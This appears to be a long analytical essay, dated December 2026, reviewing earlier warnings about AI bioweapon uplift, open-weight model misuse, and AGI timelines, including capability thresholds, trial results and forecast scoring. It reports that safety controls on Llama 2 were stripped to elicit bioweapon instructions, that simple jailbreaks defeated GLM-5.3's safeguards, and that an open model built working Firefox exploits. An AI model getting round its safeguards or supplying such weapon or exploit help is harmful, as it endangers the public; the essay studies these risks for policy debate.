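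By then, Anthropic used two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can significantly help threat actors such as expert-backed teams create weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. For Mythos Preview, the company found it "hard to be confident" about CB-1 and judged that the model did not reach CB-2.

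Anthropic treated its successor, Mythos 5, as having CB-1 capabilities. It still placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same CB-1 and CB-2 verdicts on Mythos 5.1. In an outside review, MCNAIR found that the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on people's assessments of the model's strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance. Such assessments are slow to repeat and hard for outsiders to check.

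Real use has also begun to raise concerns. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). These users had scientific training, unlike the amateurs in the 2023 warnings.

### From test scores to the risk of an epidemic

A legislator can't tell from a result such as 4.3 critical failures how likely an attack is. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to connect the two for one scenario, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. Righetti estimated the baseline chance at 0.15 per cent a year, with 2,000 expected deaths a year. If AI models crossed two thresholds and nobody took further precautions, the chance would rise to 1.0 per cent and expected deaths to 14,000 a year.

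One threshold is met if a randomized trial shows that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza. The other is met if AI helps people write attack plans that a panel like RAND's would call satisfactory.

The estimate assumes that crossing the thresholds would raise the number of people able to engineer a virus and get past existing defences from 89,000 to 981,000, an 11-fold increase. The risk rises only about sevenfold because Righetti assumed that the newcomers would be much less likely to try. The assumed rates are about 0.3 attempts a year per million biologists with laboratory PhDs and 0.06 per million science and engineering graduates, which is double the graduates' baseline rate. The estimate also assumes that one attempt in five would start an epidemic, killing about 2.5 million people.

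The figures for intent are especially hard to check. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history. The United States alone trains nearly 10,000 biologists to PhD level each year, so a lack of skill is not the only thing preventing attacks. Righetti's 90 per cent ranges reflect this uncertainty. They overlap, running from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent at baseline and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with AI.

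The Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey in which six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year. These figures are similar to Righetti's, which is mildly reassuring, but people who have just read an estimate tend to stay near it.

The models of mid-2025 did not cross the first threshold. The results of the laboratory trial, which Righetti helped lead, make a 10-point gain unlikely even on easier tasks than the threshold describes. Righetti wrote for METR that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk because of the result. But when the risk is this low, years without an attack are only weak evidence of safety.

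### How the claims of 2023 have fared

Of these warnings, Soice and colleagues' prediction that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible has proved the least accurate. Nobody can test its claim about agents that scientists had yet to identify, but the laboratory trial tested its claim about untrained people. In that trial, 73 of 77 novices did not complete the core tasks, even with models free of safety filters, a stocked laboratory and eight weeks, so the claim of wide access was wrong for the models of 2025.

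Anthropic estimated in 2023 that a model without safeguards helped slightly more than the internet did, and that the gap was growing. That estimate has held up well for written work. Critics such as ITIF replied that chatbots add little because the information is already online. This was reasonable about GPT-4 but no longer holds up, since in 2026 both novices and biologists with PhDs did significantly better with models than with the internet alone.

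Amodei warned of a "substantial risk" that models would supply all the missing specialist knowledge within a period that ended in July 2026. The closest public test came about three months before that date, when Anthropic gave biologists Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Every resulting protocol contained mistakes that would have made it fail, so the model had not supplied all the missing knowledge.

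The model had come close enough to the CB-1 threshold that Anthropic could not confidently say whether it had crossed, and the company treated the next model in the series as crossing it. "Substantial risk" was therefore a defensible description of what was coming. Amodei's remark under questioning that the dangers were "likely" in that period went further than the evidence supports, and the dangers he said might arrive in 2024 did not. The main evidence for his forecast also comes from the company he runs. Because Anthropic and others added safeguards, the lack of an attack is only weak evidence against his forecast.

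Nobody yet knows whether the models of 2026 would help novices in a wet lab, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues were still looking to future trials for the answer. Righetti expects it to be harder to test whether AI makes trained biologists more dangerous, because expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and success in new research is harder to define. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti has proposed repeating such trials about twice a year, but only as a check on models that companies can still withdraw or restrict, since the results would come too late for a model that anyone can download.

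## Whether open-weight models brought the harms predicted

By December 2026, people had been able to download capable chatbots for more than three years. Some had used open-weight models to hurt others, most clearly by making sexual images of real people without their consent. No publicly known mass-casualty attack had involved an open-weight model. The absence of such an attack is weaker evidence against the warnings than it may seem, because most of them concerned models much stronger than those available for download in 2023, and open-weight models of that strength had been out for only months.

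### Claims about Llama 2 and claims about its successors

Some early worries were about models already in circulation. On 6 June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, a large language model that had leaked online that March. They feared its misuse in "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment" and other wrongdoing, which were ordinary harms that even a weak model might slightly worsen.

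At a closed Senate forum on 13 September 2023, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, reportedly said that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Llama 2, which then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Washington Post, in a report carried by the Press Herald, attributed the exchange to two people who spoke anonymously. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, a retelling from March 2024, added that Zuckerberg found the information with a Google search and that the room burst out laughing. Neither detail appears in the September report.

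Harris was right that the safeguards were weak, as the MIT hackathon showed a month later. But he didn't show that the model provided uplift, because he offered no evidence that its frightening instructions were correct or better than a search engine's. Zuckerberg replied with a one-sentence argument about marginal risk, but he offered no comparison either.

Later evidence supports Zuckerberg's argument, at least about Llama 2. Nobody in the hackathon got enough information from the altered model to obtain the virus. On a score that the research firm SemiAnalysis compiled from four benchmarks, Llama 2 got 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, got 75.7. If the much stronger GPT-4 gave trained biologists at most a mild uplift, Llama 2 can hardly have transformed what an amateur could do. But Zuckerberg's argument held only while models stayed weak. By 2026, novices with the newest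 models were answering questions that novices with only the internet could not.

Most advocates limited their warnings to later models. Gopal and colleagues wrote about "future" weights, and Lessig made the same distinction. After the forum, Sam Altman told reporters that some open-source releases were "totally fine", but that there might be things in the future that developers would not want to release that way. The Future Society was an exception, because its threshold for existential risk included Llama 2. The best evidence against such claims is Llama 2's poor performance, rather than the absence of a disaster.

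### Working a misuse through the six steps

The framework that Kapoor and colleagues published in February 2024 would have required both Harris and Zuckerberg to supply the missing comparison. The researchers applied it to two examples and found a serious added risk in one of them, sexual images made without the subject's consent.

According to the paper, the threat comes mostly from individuals and online groups who make sexualized images by altering pictures of people they know or of public figures. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a single Telegram bot built on older techniques had already produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Defences also existed, mainly on the platforms where such images spread, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinated their removal.

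The fourth step is to find evidence that open models make things worse, and here the researchers had some. A user could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared the fine-tuned model, people with no skill could use it. A company that runs a closed image generator can block such requests, but users of an open one can easily get around any block. By early 2024, people had made vast numbers of these images with open models, and several incidents had done clear harm.

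New defences looked difficult because many of the models run on a phone or a laptop. The researchers thought authorities could still act against models tailored for the purpose and against distribution of the images. They warned that people could keep misusing old models even if future ones had good safeguards, and that abusers could move to encrypted or anonymous services.

By contrast, the researchers judged the added risk low for their other example, automated searching for security flaws in software. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same AI models, and the researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. They said their judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the latest tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved.

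The researchers found six earlier studies incomplete, and four of these offered no evidence of added risk. The hackathon paper was one of the four, and it also left out the existing risk, the ease of defence and the uncertainties. The researchers cautioned that an incomplete study can still be right. The one on intimate imagery, for example, skipped two steps of their framework, but the harm was real. They also acknowledged that the framework cannot weigh a release's benefits against its risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of, and they left AI takeover out of their analysis.

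Bengio and colleagues raised a different objection in the 2025 International AI Safety Report. If officials compare each new model only with those already available, every release may look harmless while the total risk climbs. They likened this to the frog that supposedly stays in the pan because the water warms slowly. If each of 20 releases raised the yearly chance of an attack by 5% of its previous level, no single increase would look alarming, but the final chance would be more than two and a half times the original (1.05^20 ≈ 2.65). Assessors can avoid this by comparing every release with one fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet before chatbots.

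### The NTIA's advice to wait and watch

The NTIA weighed these arguments in order to advise the president. It received 332 public comments and considered three options: restricting the release of weights, monitoring open models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), published on 30 July, recommended monitoring. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

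NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights "at this time", and the agency's fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) referred to "currently available systems". The agency wanted the government to keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. It also asked for standing indicators and thresholds, so that officials would know when to reconsider.

The agency's advice was sensible for the models of 2024. Nothing researchers have learned since suggests that restricting Llama 2 or its immediate successors would have prevented a biological attack. But the advice gave neither opponents nor advocates of regulation grounds to claim that the agency had found future open models safe or dangerous.

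### Which harms arrived

Intimate imagery is the best-documented harm from open models. It came from image generators rather than chatbots, and Harris and Hinton had warned about other harms. Kapoor and colleagues also thought that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse might overwhelm the police.

The crimes that the senators' letter warned about are harder to measure. A developer cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers, so nobody can count the scam emails written with LLaMA. Kapoor and colleagues found references to dark-web advertisements for AI tools that hunt for security flaws, but could not tell whether those tools used open models. People may have used open models for fraud, but the evidence does not show whether the amount was negligible or large.

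The evidence on hacking has changed most since 2024. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model studied security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Nobody was harmed, but the result casts doubt on the assumption behind the low rating of 2024, because better tools for defenders are little help to users who have not yet received the update.

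Safeguards were easy to bypass. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the model's protections between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, so they have an interest in the result. However, the UK AI Security Institute found much the same with earlier open models, reporting in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one model occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked again a few times. Z.ai evidently saw some danger in GLM-5.3 too, since it held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

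The evidence on biology is thinner. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the model was a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the sensitive ones. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had described as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

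So anyone may have been able to download a model on that cusp since June 2026. The inference is shaky because models with similar overall ability can differ in biology, and because OpenAI's description was a precautionary judgement, not a measurement of what novices achieved. Still, open models have become much more capable, which was the condition in the 2023 warnings.

### Why a quiet three years prove little

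Nearly three and a half years passed between the release of Llama 2 and December 2026. If open models create the same chance of catastrophe every year, that chance would have to be above about 59 per cent for a period of this length without a catastrophe to be surprising, meaning it had a probability below 5 per cent.

If the true chance of harm were 0.3 per cent a year, the world would get through such a period unharmed 99 times in 100. Someone who began by thinking that estimate and zero risk equally likely should now give the 0.3 per cent estimate a probability of 49.7 per cent, down from 50.

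Even this calculation overstates how much the absence of rarer harms shows, because it treats Llama 2 and GLM-5.3 as equally dangerous, whereas the conditional warnings apply only to the last few months. Three years is enough time to test predictions of frequent harms. Intimate images appeared in large numbers soon after open image generators did, and if they had not, it would have been reasonable to conclude by now that the fear was exaggerated.

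### How far open models trail closed ones

The NTIA asked the government to track how long a capability takes to pass from closed models to open ones. Defenders can use this lag to prepare. The lag also determines how soon a warning about closed models applies to open models, whose safeguards can't be enforced.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first publicly available closed model that had matched an open model's score on a general index. When the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December no open model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

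The lag in hacking appears to be longer. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

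It is not clear that open models are catching up in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The measured lag also depends on the test. In *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, it was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for public test questions.

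A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. By Raschka's measure, the earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release, but it scored 32.2 per cent in a government test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). When the leading models improve that quickly, a model three months behind may lack the most dangerous skills, though it may soon gain them.

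### Two cases for not fighting open release

Some people who take these dangers seriously still advise against campaigning to stop open releases. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He considered open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make bioweapons, which Anthropic had been unable to rule out for Opus 4. He estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping them closed and well guarded.

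Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year is an average, and in most years nobody would die. It comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic as lethal as COVID-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people. He thought open release would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would add an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points or a deadlier pandemic.

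Righetti's figures for attacks by individuals and very small groups imply about 12,000 extra deaths a year, roughly an eighth of Greenblatt's estimate, even though Righetti assumed a larger increase in the chance of an epidemic. Much of the difference therefore comes from how many people each assumed an epidemic would kill. Greenblatt's estimate also applies only to models that help amateurs, and the 2025 laboratory trial did not show that models from that year could.

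Greenblatt valued a life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He called it "a large tax in blood" and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open release were as large. But he was more worried about AI taking control from humanity, which he gave a roughly 30 per cent chance. Open weights let outside researchers study how models work internally and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thought these benefits probably outweighed the deaths, and that a fight with supporters of open models would be politically damaging. He therefore did not favour campaigning against such releases, but he would not campaign for them either.

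If a year of open release killed a hundred thousand people, about one in 80,000 of the world's population, it would still save as many lives as it took, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 80,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure of its direction, and Greenblatt accepted that open models might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. A commenter saw little evidence that safety researchers had used the largest open models, and thought that small ones provided most of the benefit.

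Greenblatt thought open release would probably become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or copy themselves and survive without human help. Even then, he was unsure that campaigning against it would be worthwhile. In the meantime, he wanted developers to remove dangerous virology from the training data, which he guessed might cut the biological risk by half or two-thirds. He thought much better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of that risk.

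Scott Alexander gave similar advice for different reasons in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*. More than a hundred companies had just signed a letter in favour of open weights, and Alexander thought that fighting them would fail and use up all of the safety advocates' goodwill. He was neutral about a ban. He thought governments ignore approaching disasters but react strongly, even excessively, to the first small one. He argued that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so an attack that kills two people instead of one would lead to a ban before far deadlier attacks became possible. He also expected closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone else.

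Alexander took comfort from Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, in which the median number of deaths from attacks by non-state groups is zero. The median is the wrong measure for this danger, because if 99 attacks kill nobody and the hundredth kills a million people, the median is zero but the average is 10,000. Alexander himself raised a better objection, that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack in time to serve as a warning. But he thought it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments enough.

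His plan also depends on a ban working after the first attack. Even if a ban stopped the next release, people who had already saved earlier models would still have them. By Raschka's measure, those models in December 2026 included one that matched a closed model only three months old.

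## Whether forecasts of rapid capability gains were inflated

Most of the warnings about biology and open weights relied on forecasts of how fast models would improve. By late 2026, those forecasts had been fairly accurate about speed, and one of Hinton's already looked too cautious. But most of the dates advocates gave for human-level AI had not yet arrived, and no company had used its own AI to get so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

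### What advocates told the public and the Senate

Hinton alone gave several forecasts. In addition to the range of five to 20 years in his Cambridge lecture, he said in 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, was "maybe only five years away", as quoted by Musto of Fox News. Analytics India Magazine reported that in April 2024 he put a probability of 0.5 on AI becoming smarter than people within 20 years. A year after that, he gave a range of four to 19 years. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* called this a significant acceleration since an interview in March 2023. But the new range, 2029–2044, was a year later than the Cambridge lecture's 2028–2043.

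Bengio told senators in July 2023 that human-level AI could come within two decades and possibly within a few years. He worried most that it would arrive within five years, because governments would probably need longer to prepare. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), sent to a US advisory committee nine days later, he estimated that misuse of AI would directly threaten democracy and national security in one to three years.

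The most detailed forecast was *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and said the same of models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He extrapolated from growth of about threefold a year in the computing power used to train leading models, and roughly another threefold a year from better algorithms. In his comparison, four years of such growth had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, helped by changes that would turn chatbots into agents able to work on their own.

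His estimate was a little high. The two trends together come to about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years, but he told readers to expect about 100,000-fold. Reaching that figure would require something more, such as a computing cluster costing over $100 billion, which he described only as plausible. He did warn that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and that progress could stall if they found no way around the shortage. In August 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objected that the essay's assumptions needed more scrutiny.

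Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, was more precise. The same June, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*, he gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2027. He also gave a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

Two more former OpenAI insiders testified to the Senate on 17 September 2024. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) said that AGI might be only three years away, though "significant gaps" remained. It used OpenAI's definition of AGI, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) reported what people inside the companies expected, but said that Toner herself did not know how long there was to prepare.

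| Forecaster and date | Wording | Stated probability | Deadline or range | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | Machines smarter than people in "more like five to 20" years | None | 2028–2043 | Range not yet reached |
| Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level AI "within the next two decades, and possibly within the next few years" | None | 2043 | Open |
| Bengio, August 2023 | Threats to democracy and national security in "1 to 3 years" | None | August 2024–August 2026 | Range over; wording too loose for a clear verdict |
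| Hinton, April 2024 | AI smarter than people "in the next 20 years" | 50 per cent | 2044 | Open |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" | None | End of 2027 | Open; AI leads part of the research at one leading company |
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | AGI "could arrive by 2027", in Fox Business's paraphrase | 50 per cent | Start or end of 2027 | Open |
| Saunders, September 2024 | AGI "could be built in as little as three years" | None | September 2027 at the earliest | Open |
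| Toner, September 2024, on company insiders | "within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as 1-3 years" | None | September 2025–2044 | One-year estimate failed; the rest open |

Only two of these eight forecasts came with a probability. "Plausible" could mean 5 per cent to one senator and 60 per cent to another. Even "by 2027" is ambiguous. Aschenbrenner's chapter makes clear he meant the end of 2027, but Kokotajlo's reported remark could also mean 1 January, which was less than four weeks away in early December 2026.

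Bengio's forecast to the advisory committee is the only one whose full time range has passed. By August 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3, which built working attacks on recent versions of Firefox. Bengio was right if a "direct threat" to national security means the ability to do damage, but the case for his forecast is much weaker if the phrase means actual damage.

Two reviews have graded Aschenbrenner's essay, both with a lot of help from AI. *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026) used Claude to check the main claims. It found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of his predictions, test scores had broadly met them, and revenue was behind. It also found that nobody yet had the AI "drop-in coworker" he had described, and that AGI by 2027, which had looked implausible six months earlier, had become more credible again. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rated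 three predictions on track, four still open or too early to grade, and one, that open models would fade, clearly wrong.

### Speed, a runaway lead and disaster

In June 2024, Benzinga said in the headline of *Terminator In Real Life?* that Hinton had warned of a human "wipe out" in five to 20 years. In Cambridge, he had given that range for machines to become smarter than people, not for human extinction. Toner's testimony quotes him as giving people "a better than even chance" of surviving that.

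The headline combined three claims that need separate evidence: that models would improve fast, that a single company would pull far ahead because its AI would do AI research and so improve itself, and, most gravely, that disaster would follow. Someone can believe that models will improve very quickly and still expect several companies to keep pace, or expect people to stay in control.

Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 per cent and the chance of catastrophe, with no date, at 70 per cent. A careless reader could combine these into a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2027. Even if disaster followed immediately in 70 per cent of the cases where AGI arrived by then, the chance of catastrophe by 2027 would be 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 per cent, which is still extraordinarily alarming.

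Aschenbrenner stated the self-improvement claim most plainly. His forecast was conditional on AGI. Once it existed, he wrote, hundreds of millions of copies could do AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year.

Other advocates did not assume that one company would win. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a Senate forum in December 2023, Bengio described the danger of a single closed system being far more capable than all the others. He proposed several government-funded, non-profit laboratories in different democracies, so that if one AI went rogue, the rest could help defend against it. Saunders and Toner also described competing companies, and thought the competition itself was dangerous because it pushed them to hurry.

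### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, after its leaders had set very high expectations. Sam Altman had said in late 2024 that AGI might come in 2025, and wrote in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalled these statements along with Elon Musk's suggestion that AGI might arrive in 2025 or 2026. GPT-5 was an incremental improvement with a clumsy launch, and the hype collapsed. Much of that hype had come from people selling AI, though safety advocates were also partly blamed.

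On 9 August David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." The economist Tyler Cowen reproduced the full post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. Sacks said the doomers had predicted that a leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He argued that the top models were instead getting similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specializing in areas such as coding and maths. He added that five large American companies were competing, and that open models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. Models still needed heavy prompting and checking, he wrote, and were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives.

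Sacks did not think progress had stopped. He praised the models' improvement, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quoted his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He had called fears of job disruption as overhyped as AGI, but Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, pointed to early signs that AI was disrupting jobs.

Sacks's facts about competition were right, and they are evidence against forecasts of a runaway leader by 2025. But they hardly bear on Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a leader pulls away only once AI can do AI research. No company had reached that point in August 2025, and companies could overtake each other for years before one did. Sacks also found competition reassuring partly because it spreads power among several companies. Bengio had wanted several laboratories for much the same reason, but under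 democratic control.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further than Sacks. He wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

In *GPT-5*, on the thezvi newsletter, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch and that the model was only a small step up from its predecessors. But he argued that people were using the wrong baseline. OpenAI had released several strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had already seen most of the improvement by the time GPT-5 arrived. GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether making models bigger had stopped improving them, because it was not especially big. Altman said that OpenAI could have made a giant model but lacked the chips to serve everyone who would want it, so it had aimed for a smart model that was cheap to run.

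Mowshowitz compared Krishnan's claim to telling someone in 1911 that a 1906 warning of war between the great powers had been a false alarm. He thought Krishnan would have had a point if "imminent" meant within six months or a year. In March 2025 Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and Mowshowitz conceded that this prediction was definitively false.

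The sceptics' forecasts were closer to the advocates' than their rhetoric suggested. Gary Marcus, who argued in *The New York Times* that the fever dream of imminent superintelligence was breaking, expected AGI in roughly eight to 15 years. Counted from 2025, that is 2033 to 2040, entirely within the range Hinton gave in the Cambridge lecture.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Mathematical results in 2026 were evidence against reading GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress was running out. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve. Many other results in computer science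 had relied on it. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, also with AI.

In June, Fortune (2026) reported Hinton's prediction that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. A decade looks far too long, though it is arguable whether AI had already surpassed them by December, because people still guided some of the work and P versus NP remained open.

AI's results in mathematics may overstate its ability in other work, because a computer can check a proof and few other jobs give such quick and certain feedback. AI research is a harder test and matters more for self-improvement. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Aschenbrenner's claim that models might do an AI researcher's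 work by 2027 was therefore reasonable, although Claude did not yet lead most of the work even at Anthropic.

Amodei's forecast about code failed, but it later came true at Anthropic. The company reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code contributions in September 2026, a year after the latest date he had given. Anthropic is about the easiest place for that to happen, because it is a software company whose product is an AI that writes code. In 2025 he probably misjudged how quickly other people would change the way they work more than he misjudged what models could do.

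The prediction of a runaway leader had still not come true. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* described Anthropic as having a strong lead in coding agents earlier in 2026, with OpenAI always close behind and then roughly level. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model second, behind Anthropic's. Such rankings cover only released models, so a company could be hiding a lead. But results from October suggest that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was far ahead in private. An internal Claude model found the core of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, and OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later.

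Sacks has been right about competition for more than a year. But the warning was about what happens after AI begins to lead a sizeable share of the research at Anthropic, which it had done only in the previous few months. The lack of a disaster also doesn't show whether AI that outperforms people at most work would be safe, since nobody had built it.

### Experts who still expect decades

Many forecasters remained far more cautious than Kokotajlo or Saunders. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century. This standard is much higher than OpenAI's definition of AGI. A system that outperformed people at most work but remained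 a mediocre diplomat would meet OpenAI's standard but not the institute's. The difference in definition therefore explains some of the 20-year gap between the two sets of dates, but probably not all of it.

The panel answered in April and May, before the wave of mathematical results. It also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, which can be checked much sooner. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, when AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. By December, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This doesn't establish an 80 per cent success rate on METR's test, but both groups' forecasts were probably too low, which is a reason to put less confidence in the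 dates of 2047 and 2050.

Forecasters on the other side have changed their minds too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracked a number of public forecasts and found that forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for AI that can fully take over coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches that milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's dates had since moved slightly earlier.

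By Kokotajlo's own reckoning in early 2026, his even odds of AGI by 2027 had been somewhat too high, since taking over coding is an easier goal than AGI. Critics sometimes treat the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario he and others published in April 2025, as a firm prediction. According to Longterm Wiki, the group said in a later post that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

### How to score a forecast

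If a weather forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on two, the forecaster was not wrong about the eight dry days, because each forecast also gave an 80 per cent chance of no rain. One dry day is almost no evidence of the forecaster's skill.

A common way to score a set of forecasts is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average, and lower is better:

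Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A weather forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days, two of which turn out wet, has a Brier score of (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10, or 0.16, where lower is better. A rival who always says that it will not rain is right on eight days but scores 0.20, because each wet day incurs the maximum penalty. An alarmist who says 60 per cent every day scores 0.32. Exaggerating a risk therefore worsens the score, and so does dismissing it because it usually doesn't happen.

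Kokotajlo's 50 per cent forecast of AGI will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by the forecast date, so that result alone can't show whether he forecast well. "Strikingly plausible" can't be scored because it doesn't give a probability.

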